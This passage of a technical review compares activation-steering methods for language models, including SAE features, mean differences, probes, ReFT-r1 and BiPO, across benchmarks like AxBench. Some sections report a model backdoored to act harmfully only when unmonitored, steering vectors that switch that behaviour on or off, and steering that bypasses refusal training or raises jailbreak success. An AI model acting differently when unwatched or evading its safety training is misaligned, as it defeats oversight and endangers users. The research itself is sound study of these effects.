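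AxBench is a more independent test. A language model grades each steered text 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. It is zero if any grade is zero. Arad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B with the benchmark's own features and discarded those with low output scores:

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
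|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| All, as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |

The reported two- to threefold improvement is relative to the published AxBench scores. In the paper's own experiment, the strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the improvement over the published scores was present before filtering.

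Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores are higher because they sampled different instructions or because grading by a language model is unstable. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the grader, and Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini. Another likely reason is the order of averaging. AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each text and then averages over texts. Arad and colleagues average each grade over five texts and then take the harmonic mean, which can't give a lower score and often gives a higher one. Two texts with grades of (2, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 2) score 0 by the AxBench method and 1.2 by theirs.

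The paper's scores for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are hard to compare with the published scores of other methods, because discarding a feature also removes its concept from the test, while the other methods' scores cover all the concepts. The paper reports that filtered features reach 90.7 percent of the score of the best representation-based method at layer 20. However, it calculates that percentage from the 0.602 scored by LoRA, which finetunes a model by training small additions to its weights. The best representation-based method was ReFT-r1, which scored 0.630, so the filtered features reach 86.7 percent of the best score.

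Still, the filter raised scores within a single experiment, so it seems to identify features that steer better than average. If a concept's own feature steers badly, though, the filter doesn't provide another one.

### Combining many features

A direction can also combine many features. The usual method is to run contrastive texts through the SAE, rank features by a statistic such as the difference in average activity between the two sets of texts, and sum the decoder vectors of the top k features, weighted by their activity.

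The sum of all the SAE's features, each weighted by its difference in average activity, is the difference between the average reconstructions. This equals the mean difference, apart from the SAE's errors. Selecting features therefore keeps only some parts of the mean difference.

It also matters whether subtraction comes before or after the SAE encoding. Mayne and colleagues ran a mean-difference vector for corrigibility through an SAE and got almost the same top features as for a vector of zeros. The top feature's activity was 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zeros. A steering vector is much shorter than an ordinary activation, so the encoder's bias overwhelms it. SAEs also can't represent negative amounts of a feature, but 51 percent of the features active on the corrigibility texts were more active on the negative examples. Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the positive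 and negative examples separately and then subtracting, which avoids both problems.

In August 2026, Liu, Wang and Zou argued in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* that rankings miss useful features because SAEs often split one concept into several similar features, some of which rank low. Using more features isn't a solution, because success rose quickly at first, then levelled off or fell as the number selected increased from 100 to 1,500. When they selected 100 features and replaced the lower-ranked half with random features from ranks 51 to 150, some of the resulting sets steered better than the original.

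Liu and colleagues' method takes high-ranked features as a core and adds the features whose decoder vectors have the highest cosine similarity to them, giving less weight to less similar features. They tested it on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B with four ways of ranking features and three tasks. The success rate rose in all 24 combinations, but by less than 3 percentage points in 21 of them. The largest gain was from 80.8 to 85.3 percent, on making Llama's text less toxic.

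Gains this small are hard to interpret. The paper gives a gain of 0.02 points in one table and 1.65 in another for detoxifying Gemma-2-2B with features ranked by mean difference. The neighbouring features also aren't always related in meaning. The closest neighbour of a feature labelled as medical test results was a feature for punctuation that marks pauses.

### Jørgensen and Hansen's reply to AxBench

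Jørgensen and Hansen present their May 2026 paper as a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags, such as "baseball" or "alcohol", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They treated each SAE feature as a classifier that detects a tag if the feature is active on a large enough share of a post's tokens. They then scored each feature-tag pair with a measure that heavily penalises features that are also active on posts without the tag.

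They removed tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001, then kept the 50 best pairs for each forum. They clamped the chosen features at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B and tried 20 strengths for every pair.

On several forums, the overall steering score was close to AxBench's published score for LoRA. Prompting the model to mention the concept worked better overall, though the two methods scored nearly the same when graded only on whether the concept was present. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model with the alcohol feature answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking.

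Wu and colleagues tuned the steering strength for each concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen incorrectly say that AxBench used one strength for all features. Wu and colleagues state that they selected the strength for each method "independently for every concept", and they plot the distribution of the selected values. They tried 14 factors, each multiplied by the feature's maximum activity, and used five instructions to choose the factor and five to test it. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the strength for each feature, but more finely, with 20 strengths and repeated cross-validation on 20 instructions.

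Jørgensen and Hansen's control also makes tuning an unlikely explanation for their results. They evaluated 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, and the scores were about as low as in AxBench, so the improvement must come mainly from their choice of features and concepts.

The way the concepts were chosen favoured SAEs. AxBench starts with a list of concepts and measures how well each method steers towards them. Jørgensen and Hansen started with about 131,000 features and many tags, and tested only the pairs that matched best, so tags without a matching feature were left out. Their concepts also seem to be easier, since prompting scored higher on them than on the Neuronpedia labels. The LoRA score they compare with comes from AxBench's concepts, so LoRA might also have scored higher on the tags.

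AxBench also differs in that it used layers 20 and 31, added decoder vectors instead of clamping, and used SAEs with more active features per token. The last difference probably matters little, because Jørgensen and Hansen found similar steering with sparser and denser SAEs.

Their selection does find features that steer well. When they went back to the Neuronpedia labels, the features they had selected still steered better than random ones, even without the output-score filter. The filter made only a modest difference, as it did for Arad and colleagues at the same threshold of 0.001.

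The paper shows that some SAE features steer about as well as finetuning, and that labelled data can help find them. It leaves open how well SAEs work for a concept chosen in advance, which AxBench tests. Jørgensen and Hansen also couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with another public set of SAEs.

### Features depend on the random seed

Whether a concept has a good feature depends partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They matched the features of one SAE to those of another and counted a pair as shared if its encoder vectors and its decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

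When sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 131,000 features were trained on Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, only 30 percent of their features were shared. The figure was 42 percent for SAEs with about 32,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had clear interpretations, so any single SAE is probably missing some interpretable features. SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active were less stable across seeds than those that penalise the sum of the activations.

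Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across seeds account for most of the performance in reconstructing activations and predicting text. The other features have weak individual effects and mostly respond to rare surface forms. In a synthetic model, different seeds recovered the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into different features.

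A failure to steer with a feature from one SAE may therefore not recur with an SAE trained from a different seed. Researchers can't test this with Gemma Scope because all its SAEs started from the same seed, as its developers told Paulo and Belrose.

### Training a vector on the model's output

The methods in this group freeze the model's weights, add a vector v at one layer, and adjust v by gradient descent. They differ in the texts they use and in what they optimise.

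| Method | Training texts | What training increases |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised steering vector | Responses that express the concept | Probability of those responses |
| ReFT-r1 | Responses that express the concept | The same, with a strength that depends on detecting the concept |
| BiPO | Pairs of opposite responses | Probability of one response relative to the other |
| Single-example optimisation | One prompt and one target text | Probability of the target text, or of avoiding it |

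As Wu and colleagues recount, early work on steering vectors in 2022 already trained them to make a model produce a given output. Their own supervised steering vector is a version of this. It maximises

Σ_t log P(y_t | y_<t, x), with every activation h_i replaced by h_i + v

where x is the instruction and y_t is the t-th token of a response that expresses the concept. The objective doesn't include any negative examples, so the vector can improve its score by promoting anything the responses have in common. In AxBench, this could include the style of GPT-4o-mini, which wrote them. The method had the lowest steering score of all those tested. One possible reason is that training fits the vector for use with a coefficient of 1, while the benchmark rescales it.

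### ReFT-r1

Wu and colleagues' other trained method, ReFT-r1, uses one vector w of length one both to detect the concept and to steer. It first computes a detection score for each token:

a_i = max(0, h_i·w)

It then averages the k highest scores in the sequence and uses the result as the steering coefficient for every token:

h_i ← h_i + (1/k)(Σ_{j in top k} a_j) w

Training minimises

−Σ_t log P(y_t | y_<t, x) + λ Σ_{i not in top k} a_i

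where the probabilities are those of the steered model. To lower the first term, w has to make the responses more probable. The second term penalises detection scores outside the top k, so w should respond strongly to a few tokens and hardly at all to the others. When using the trained vector, one drops the detection step and adds w with an ordinary coefficient.

ReFT-r1 learns a vector, w, that is like an SAE feature with the same encoder and decoder vector. A mean difference only has to describe how two sets of activations differ, whereas w has to detect a concept and also change the output when added to the activations. ReFT-r1 was the only steering method in AxBench to come close to finetuning. It costs less than one cent per concept for 144 examples, and its performance levelled off with fewer.

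### Preference-trained vectors

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO) in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* because they doubted that activations at an answer letter represent behaviour. In one test, they gave Llama 2 a question about secretly keeping buried gold, appended the letter of the greedy answer, and added the mean-difference vector for wealth-seeking. The model then generated advice against keeping the gold. The activation at the letter came from a text that included the greedy answer, but the model would not have continued the text in line with that answer.

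BiPO uses a question q with two complete responses, r_T showing the target behaviour and r_O the opposite. Let Δ_T(u) be the change in the log-probability of r_T when one adds a vector u to the activations, and let Δ_O(u) be the same for r_O. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(dβ[Δ_T(dv) − Δ_O(dv)])

where σ is now the logistic function, β controls how far the steered model departs from the original, and d is +1 or −1 at random. When d is +1, training makes adding v favour the target response. When d is −1, it makes subtracting v favour the opposite response. A mean difference has no such guarantee of working in both directions.

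The start of training shows why the result can differ from the mean difference. BiPO starts with v = 0. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of η, the first step gives

v = (ηβ/2)(g_T − g_O)

where g_T is the average gradient of the log-probability of r_T with respect to the added vector, and g_O is the same for r_O. For a logistic probe, as Im and Li showed, the first step gives the difference between average activations. Here it gives a difference between average gradients, which depend on how the later layers respond to a change. (Cao and colleagues use an optimiser that rescales each coordinate, so their actual first step differs somewhat.)

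In the two-dimensional politeness example, the mean difference is (2, 0). Suppose the later layers compute the log-odds of a polite reply as x + y. The gradient then points along (1, 1), at 45° to the mean difference. A vector along the gradient raises the log-odds 41 percent more than a vector of the same length along the mean difference. But it also changes y, whose average is the same in polite and impolite texts, so it may have side effects that the objective doesn't measure.

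BiPO also replaces answer letters with full responses, so if it steers better than a mean difference taken at answer letters, the improvement could come from the texts, the training, or both. Researchers still use BiPO. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes 32 BiPO vectors for relationship-seeking behaviour in the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

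### Vectors trained on one example

Trained vectors don't always need a dataset. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a researcher's blog post about their own paper, describes vectors trained on one prompt to make a target text more or less probable, or to promote one text and suppress another. The author wanted a method for cases where contrastive pairs are unavailable because nobody knows which inputs trigger a harmful behaviour.

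One test used a model that other researchers had trained to choose harmful actions only when the prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. Their mean-difference vector, computed from prompts on which the model behaved well, made the model choose harmful actions both when added and when subtracted. By contrast, adding the best vector trained on a single such prompt turned 93.4 percent of harmless choices into harmful ones, and subtracting it turned 83.4 percent of harmful choices into harmless ones.

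These figures are for the best of several vectors, and performance varied with the training example. Vectors trained on different examples had very low cosine similarity to one another. This is plausible, because many directions in a space with thousands of dimensions can raise the probability of the same text. Training on only one example also means that its peculiarities are not averaged out.

The target text can also represent the behaviour poorly. When Gemma-2-2B is made to begin an answer by calling Albert Einstein a musician, it tends to continue with "Just kidding!" and then correct itself. Single-example vectors and a mean-difference vector both removed such phrases, but the model still switched to the correct information, without warning.

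## What head-to-head comparisons of the methods found

Several research groups have compared these methods on the same models and texts. Their rankings often conflict, partly because each group set the strength of steering differently. They more consistently find that a direction can detect a concept very well and still steer poorly.

### How AxBench tests a direction

The largest comparison is AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in 2025. It covers layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each layer. The concepts come from automatically generated labels for SAE features, so many are narrow, such as error messages in server code.

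Each concept has 144 training texts. GPT-4o-mini wrote half of them by working the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. The other half are Gemma's answers to unrelated instructions and are the same for every concept.

In the detection test, each method scores every token of a new text, and the highest score becomes the text's score. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Some of the texts without the concept are deliberately hard to classify, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them around a related word used in a different sense. A direction that only detected GPT-4o-mini's style would do badly on these texts.

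In the steering test, the model answers everyday requests while the method pushes it towards the concept. Each answer's score is the harmonic mean of its three grades and ranges from 0 to 2. An average of 0.25 could therefore mean that one answer in eight was perfect and the rest each got a zero on at least one grade.

These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
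|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The mean difference, the probe and ReFT-r1 were almost equally good detectors, but ReFT-r1 steered more than five times as well as the probe. PCA and LAT also steered slightly better than the probe, though worse than the SAE features.

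Prompting steered best by a wide margin. It was a strong baseline, because another language model first wrote a prompt designed to bring out the concept. In direct comparisons with SAE features, ReFT-r1 won 81.8 percent of the time and the mean difference 58.7 percent, according to the paper's table. (Its main text gives 88.0 and 61.6.)

### Why good detectors can steer badly

In another AxBench experiment, steering got worse while detection barely changed. Wu and colleagues trained a model to predict the ReFT-r1 vector for a concept from its description alone, then tested it on concepts it hadn't seen. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the predicted vectors detected concepts about as well as the originals (0.965 against 0.966) but scored lower on steering (0.466 against 0.630). When they translated vectors from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one, detection rose slightly to 0.974 and steering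 fell to 0.541.

Two directions can perform equally well on detection tests but have different effects when used for steering. Suppose that activations have three coordinates and that the third is the same for every text. The directions (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) then rank all texts identically, so they have the same AUROC and a detection test can't distinguish them. But if we scale both to length one and add each to an activation, the first moves it by 1 along the first coordinate, while the second moves it by only 0.71. The second also moves it by 0.71 along the third coordinate, away from anything the model normally produces.

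Vectors can also steer well but detect concepts badly. Hsu and colleagues tested this in April 2026 on 11 tasks, such as translating text or writing in C++. They compared directions from their nonlinear classifier with those from LoRA and from a version of ReFT trained only to reproduce example answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier's directions detected the concept with 96.1 percent accuracy, averaged over layers, compared with 68.9 percent for the ReFT directions and 66.4 percent for random ones. But ReFT steered better, with 76.8 percent success on ten of the tasks, compared with 64.0 percent for the classifier's directions at a fixed strength.

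ReFT-r1 probably avoids this problem because its training includes detection. The ReFT version in this experiment was not trained for detection and learned from only ten examples per task.

On Qwen, even random directions detected the concept with an average accuracy of 92.4 percent at the best layer for each task. An accuracy of 95 percent at a hand-picked layer therefore shows little about the direction.

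### The effect of the layer in AxBench

The choice of layer changed some AxBench scores as much as the choice of method did:

| Steering score | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

On the 9B model, moving from layer 20 to layer 31 cut the mean difference's steering score from 0.322 to 0.158, while its detection score fell only from 0.955 to 0.921. The mean difference clearly beat the SAE features at the earlier layer of each model, but by less than 0.03 at the later one. If one group had tested the mean difference at layer 31 and another had tested SAE features at layer 20, SAE features would have appeared to steer better.

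ReFT-r1's advantage is more robust, because its lowest score, 0.401, is higher than the mean difference's best score. In these data, ReFT-r1 scores far above the other two methods, while the gap between the mean difference and SAE features is much smaller and depends on the layer.

### How AxBench sets the strength

The probe's low score may partly reflect how Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength. They multiplied each unit-length direction by a factor tuned for each concept and by the largest detection score that the direction produced on a set of texts.

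This rule tends to move activations less along directions that are good detectors, because a probe cancels noise, which narrows the range of scores. In the two-dimensional politeness example, suppose the impolite average is at the origin and the largest score is three standard deviations above the polite average. The largest score is then 5.0 along the mean difference and 3.7 along the discriminant. With equal factors, the discriminant would move activations about three-quarters as far as the mean difference.

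Tuning the factor can make up for a difference of this size. But a probe with thousands of dimensions can cancel far more noise, and the 14 factors in the search may not have steered strongly enough. For SAE features, Wu and colleagues took the largest score from Neuronpedia instead. When they recalculated it the same way as for the other methods, the average steering score fell only slightly, from 0.165 to 0.152.

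### Im and Li's comparison of estimators

Im and Li compared the mean difference, two forms of PCA and a logistic classifier on a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. They used two-option questions about seven behaviours, including refusal, corrigibility and wealth-seeking, and measured the probability of the answer that showed the target behaviour. They both added and subtracted each vector. The averages over the seven behaviours, calculated from their results, are:

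| Direction | Vector added | Vector subtracted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 71.1% | 22.6% | 48.5 |
| Classifier | 56.2% | 33.1% | 23.1 |
| PCA of differences | 53.0% | 41.5% | 11.4 |
| PCA of pooled activations | 53.0% | 44.8% | 8.2 |

The mean difference had the largest effect on all seven behaviours, whether added or subtracted. However, the vectors had very different lengths. The mean difference kept its natural length, the PCA vectors had length one, and the classifier vector's length was the standard deviation of the activations along its direction. Since the multipliers went no higher than 3, a PCA vector could move an activation by at most 3 units.

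On refusal, the PCA vectors seem to have had almost no effect. Adding the PCA vector of pooled activations gave a probability of 64.9 percent, and subtracting it gave 63.7 percent. For corrigibility, Im and Li note that the classifier vector points in a similar direction to the mean difference, and they attribute its smaller effect to its being much shorter. That part of the comparison therefore mostly reflects differences in steering strength.

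When Im and Li plotted the corrigibility activations, the examples with and without the behaviour differed along a line nearly perpendicular to the PCA direction, so a longer PCA vector would probably still have steered badly.

The choice of layer may also have favoured the mean difference. All methods used layer 13, where the mean difference worked best, but the published layer tests don't cover the other methods. The test sets also seem to have been small. Every reported accuracy is an even-numbered percentage, which fits a test set of 50 questions. At that size, the mean difference's lead over PCA on wealth-seeking (62 against 56 percent) would be three questions.

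The classifier vector did better than the mean-difference vector on questions that the unsteered model already tended to answer as desired. For all seven behaviours, adding the classifier vector raised the probability of the desired answer, by 1 to 12 percentage points, while adding the mean-difference vector lowered it, by 7 to 53 points.

These losses are hard to reconcile with the main results. For refusal, the loss was 33.5 points. The PCA vectors hardly affected refusal and left the model with about 64 percent of answers correct, so the unsteered model was probably right about as often. If so, the overall average could not have exceeded 79 percent even if all other questions had reached 100 percent, but Im and Li report 87.5 percent. They may have used different multipliers for the two tests.

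### Open-ended answers reverse part of the ranking

Im and Li also had the model write free-form answers while steering it with vectors computed from complete responses. This time they fixed the multiplier at 1 or −1, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 0 to 10. They measured a vector's effect as the average score when it was added minus the average score when it was subtracted.

The classifier had a larger effect than the mean difference on corrigibility (7.58 against 2.28), wealth-seeking (2.52 against 0.44) and survival instinct (1.46 against 0.89). The mean difference had a larger effect on the other four behaviours, but of those four effects, only the one on one-boxing (a question about prediction and choice) was larger than 1, at 2.66.

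The results for wealth-seeking and survival instinct are difficult to interpret. For these behaviours, GPT-4 was instructed to give high scores when the trait is absent, so an answer that shows no interest in wealth gets a 10. If the vectors pointed towards wealth-seeking, as their name suggests, a positive effect means they made the model less interested in wealth. Corrigibility is therefore the only behaviour on which the classifier clearly did better.

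Subtracting one score from the other can also hide a large effect. On refusal, the difference for the classifier vector was 0 because the answers scored 10 both when Im and Li added the vector and when they subtracted it. With the PCA vectors, the answers scored about 4.5 in both cases. The classifier vector apparently made the model refuse regardless of its sign, perhaps because any large disturbance had that effect. Im and Li could have tested this with a random vector of the same length.

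### When all directions have the same length

Hsu and colleagues scaled every direction to length one to avoid the problem of unequal lengths, and searched for the best strength for each task. They extracted each direction from up to 200 labelled prompts and steered four models at every layer. Then they used ten example answers per task to learn a strength that depends on the activation, and repeated the tests with it.

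These are the average success rates over the 11 tasks and four models:

| Direction | Fixed strength | Learned strength |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 68.0% | 76.1% |
| Mean difference | 66.6% | 76.4% |
| Nonlinear classifier | 66.2% | 79.3% |
| Random | 28.8% | 61.9% |

At a fixed steering strength, the estimators differed by less than 2 points on average. The mean-difference estimator did best on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the probe did best on the largest and smallest Llama models. With 50 test prompts for each of the 11 tasks, sampling error alone is about 2 points per model, so these results don't establish which estimator is best.

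Learning the strength raised the averages by 8 to 13 points, much more than changing the estimator did. The nonlinear classifier's direction was never the best at a fixed strength, but with learned strengths it came first on three models and tied for first on the fourth. Comparing estimators at one fixed strength may therefore not predict which will work best under a more flexible rule for setting the strength.

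On Qwen, a random direction with a fixed strength succeeded 32.0 percent of the time, about the same as the unsteered model. With a learned strength, it succeeded 72.4 percent of the time, more than any extracted direction with a fixed strength. In this comparison, much of the success usually credited to the direction came from training the strength. Extracted directions with learned strengths still did better on average than random directions with learned strengths.

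As in AxBench, prompting usually worked better than adding a vector at a fixed strength. With Qwen, it did so on nine of the 11 tasks. The two exceptions were making the model answer harmful requests and making it refuse toxic ones. Prompting succeeded in making it answer harmful requests 13 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the classifier's direction. Steering may be most useful where the model's training prevents it from following an instruction.

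### Steering against over-refusal

AxBench doesn't test whether steering changes other behaviour that users care about. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, a 2026 study by Goyal and Daumé from the University of Maryland, examined this problem in steering against over-refusal. Over-refusal is the tendency to reject harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should make the model answer these requests and still refuse dangerous ones.

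The comparison covered five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Four of the methods were the mean difference, a linear probe, the supervised steering vector and ReFT-r1. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, starts from the mean difference between over-refused and ordinary harmless requests. It subtracts part of that vector's component along the direction for genuine refusal, then ablates the remaining direction from the model's activations.

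For the first four methods, the positive examples were helpful answers to harmless requests, and the negative examples were refusals of requests that only sounded dangerous. In their main experiment, Goyal and Daumé added refusals of truly harmful requests to the positive examples so that the model would keep refusing them. They searched all layers and the last five token positions for the best place to intervene, and chose steering strengths that increased helpfulness without making the model answer harmful requests.

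Averaged over the four models, the changes in percentage points were:

| Method | Harmless requests answered, familiar test | Harmless requests answered, new test | Safety on harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | +17 | +25 | −3 | −19 |
| Linear probe | +15 | +28 | −4 | −16 |
| ReFT-r1 | +15 | +21 | −2 | −17 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +13 | +35 | +2 | −14 |
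| Supervised steering vector | +10 | −1 | +2 | −12 |

The familiar test used the same dataset as the training examples, and the new test used a different one. ReFT-r1 didn't show the large advantage over the probe that it had in AxBench. Two of the models already answered 84 percent of harmless requests in the familiar test, which left little room for the methods to differ, but ReFT-r1 didn't lead on the new test either.

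Steering hardly affected safety on plain harmful requests, but it made the models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Goyal and Daumé attached 25 jailbreak prompts to 100 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave safe responses 55 percent of the time without steering and 25 to 36 percent of the time with it, depending on the method.

One suggested explanation is that a jailbreak shifts the activations of a harmful request closer to those of a harmless one. A vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests would then also make it more likely to answer the jailbroken one. All five methods had this problem, including the one designed to separate over-refusal from genuine refusal.

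The supervised vector's last place depended on the training examples. When Goyal and Daumé left out the refusals of harmful requests, its average gain on the new test rose from −1 to +30 points, the highest of the four methods retested. The other three methods' gains changed much less. A plausible reason is that the supervised method trains only on positive examples, so if some of them are refusals, the vector is trained to promote refusing.

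The supervised vector also damaged general ability the most. On Qwen, accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 62 to 33 percent with the refusals included, but by only 3 points without them. The added refusals, or the different strength and layer chosen with them, seem to have caused most of the drop.

### Removing concepts from images

Comparing methods on language models is difficult because researchers have to choose layers and tokens, and usually need another model to grade the answers. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) avoided these problems in *SWORDBENCH* by studying image models. They took the final vector that each model computes for an image, removed a concept from it by directional ablation, and measured the effect on a small classifier that uses the vector. Ablation has no strength to tune, so the choice of strength can't favour one method.

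One test used photographs of faces labelled with 39 attributes, such as smiling or baldness. The classifier had to tell men from women. For each attribute, Zaigrajew and colleagues ablated its direction from images that didn't have the attribute, where a precise intervention should change nothing. They called the loss of accuracy collateral damage. The results for the image model DINOv2 were:

| Direction | Detection (AUROC) | Collateral damage (points) |
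|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Logistic probe | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Mean difference | 0.83 | 15.3 |
| PCA of pooled vectors | 0.68 | 8.26 |
| LAT | 0.56 | 2.77 |

A support vector machine is another linear classifier, which chooses the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Both classifiers were much more precise than the mean difference, the reverse of their order in AxBench. This is probably because many facial attributes are more common in one sex. If most of the bald people in the photographs are men, the mean difference for baldness also contains the difference between men and women, and ablating it removes information that the classifier uses. The mean differences for separate attributes overlapped heavily, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82 between each one and its closest neighbour, compared with 0.17 for the support vector machine.

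A second test used pairs of images that were identical except for a watermark, which lowered the classifier's accuracy. The researchers measured how much of the lost accuracy ablation restored. For one combination of watermark and image class, using the image model SigLIP, ablating the mean-difference direction restored 89 percent, compared with 61 percent for the support vector machine's direction and 51 percent for the logistic probe's. For another combination, the figures were 81, 31 and 34 percent.

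LAT did slightly better than the mean difference, restoring 96 and 85 percent, although it detected the watermark poorly. Each difference came from two versions of the same image, unlike in AxBench, and PCA on differences needs closely matched pairs like these.

The gap between detecting a change and reversing its effect was widest for damaged images. Nearly all the directions perfectly distinguished clean images from those with shot noise, a type of random noise, but ablating them restored at most 7 percent of the accuracy lost to the noise. The noise probably changes an image's vector in many ways, and a single direction can be enough to detect it without containing most of the change.

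These results come from removing directions at the last layer of image models, so they may not carry over to adding directions in the middle of a language model. But they show that the ranking of methods can reverse within one benchmark when the data change. Mean differences did badly where concepts occurred together but well where the pairs isolated the concept.

### Which rankings recur

The mean difference and the linear classifier appear in all five comparisons, and neither is consistently better:

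| Comparison | Mean difference | Logistic or linear probe | How the strength was set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, score from 0 to 2 | 0.239 | 0.098 | Multiples of the largest detection score |
| Im and Li, multiple choice | 71.1% | 56.2% | Multiples of unequal natural lengths |
| Im and Li, open-ended corrigibility | 2.28 | 7.58 | Unequal lengths, multiplier of 1 |
| Hsu and colleagues, fixed strength | 66.6% | 68.0% | Equal lengths, tuned for each task |
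| Goyal and Daumé, familiar test | +17 points | +15 points | Tuned for helpfulness and safety |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues, collateral damage on faces | 15.3 points | 0.35 points | None (ablation) |

For language models, the large differences between the mean difference and the probe occur where the rule for setting the strength treated the two directions differently. The difference almost disappeared when Hsu and colleagues gave both directions the same length and tuned the strength of each separately. But strength can't explain every result, because the mean difference clearly beat the probe in Li and colleagues' truthfulness test, where each direction also had its own tuned strength.

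Poor results for PCA recur more often. PCA steered worse than the mean difference in AxBench and on all seven of Im and Li's multiple-choice tests, although the short vectors exaggerate the gap in Im and Li's tests. The exceptions were in the image tests, where LAT did well on exact watermark pairs and pooled PCA did less collateral damage on faces.

Training a vector on the model's output often helps, but the results depend on the training objective and examples. ReFT-r1 was the best vector method in AxBench but only average at reducing over-refusal. The supervised vector came last in AxBench. In the Maryland study, it moved from last to first on the new test when the researchers removed one group of training examples.

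## How the contrast data changes the direction

A direction extracted from too few texts is noisy, and collecting more texts of the same kind solves this problem. If the texts with the concept also differ from the others in some other respect, such as length or answer format, the direction partly represents that difference. Collecting more texts of the same kind then makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the unwanted difference.

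### Sampling error

When a researcher averages the activations of n texts, the variance of each coordinate falls to 1/n of its value for a single text. Adding this up over all coordinates and both classes gives the expected squared distance between the estimated mean difference, δ̂, and the true one:

E‖δ̂ − δ‖² = tr(Σ)(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of texts with and without the concept. The trace, tr(Σ), adds up the diagonal entries of the within-class covariance, so it measures the total variance of the activations within each class.

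Suppose that activations have 4,096 entries, as in Llama-3.1-8B, and that within each class the entries are uncorrelated with a variance of 1, so the trace of each class's covariance matrix is 4,096. Suppose also that the true mean difference has a length of 10. With 50 texts per class, the expected squared error of the estimated difference is 4,096 × 2/50, or about 164. The error then has a length of about 12.8, which is longer than the true difference.

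In so many dimensions, a random error is almost perpendicular to δ. The estimate therefore has a length of about √(100 + 164) = 16.2, and its cosine similarity with δ is 10/16.2 = 0.62. Two estimates from separate sets of texts share only δ, so their cosine similarity is lower, at 100/264 = 0.38.

| Texts per class | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine between two independent estimates | d′ on new texts |
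|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 6.2 |
| 500 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 9.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 9.9 |

A detection test would not reveal this problem, because a direction can classify texts accurately and still steer badly. The direction from 50 texts per class classifies more than 99 percent of new texts correctly, and even the one from six texts per class gets 90 percent right. But a steering vector of length 10 along the 50-text direction moves activations only 6.2 units towards the concept and 7.9 units in unrelated directions.

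The variance in real models is less evenly spread. The formula for the squared error still holds, but when a few directions account for most of the variance, the cosine can vary widely between samples. Matched pairs reduce the error here too. With a correlation of 0.9 between the texts in a pair, 50 pairs give the same expected squared error as 500 unrelated texts per class.

### Split-half agreement

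Researchers don't know the true direction, but they can estimate how close they are to it. They divide the texts into two random halves, compute a direction from each, and take the cosine similarity between the two. In the example with 50 texts per class, each half has 25, and the split-half agreement r is about 0.23. Two full sets of texts would agree at

2r/(1 + r)

which gives 0.38. The square root of that, 0.62, is the estimated cosine between the full direction and the true one.

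Split-half agreement also sets a ceiling for comparisons between directions. If two directions have a true cosine of c, and independent estimates of each agree with themselves at r₁ and r₂, then the measured cosine between them is about

c√(r₁r₂)

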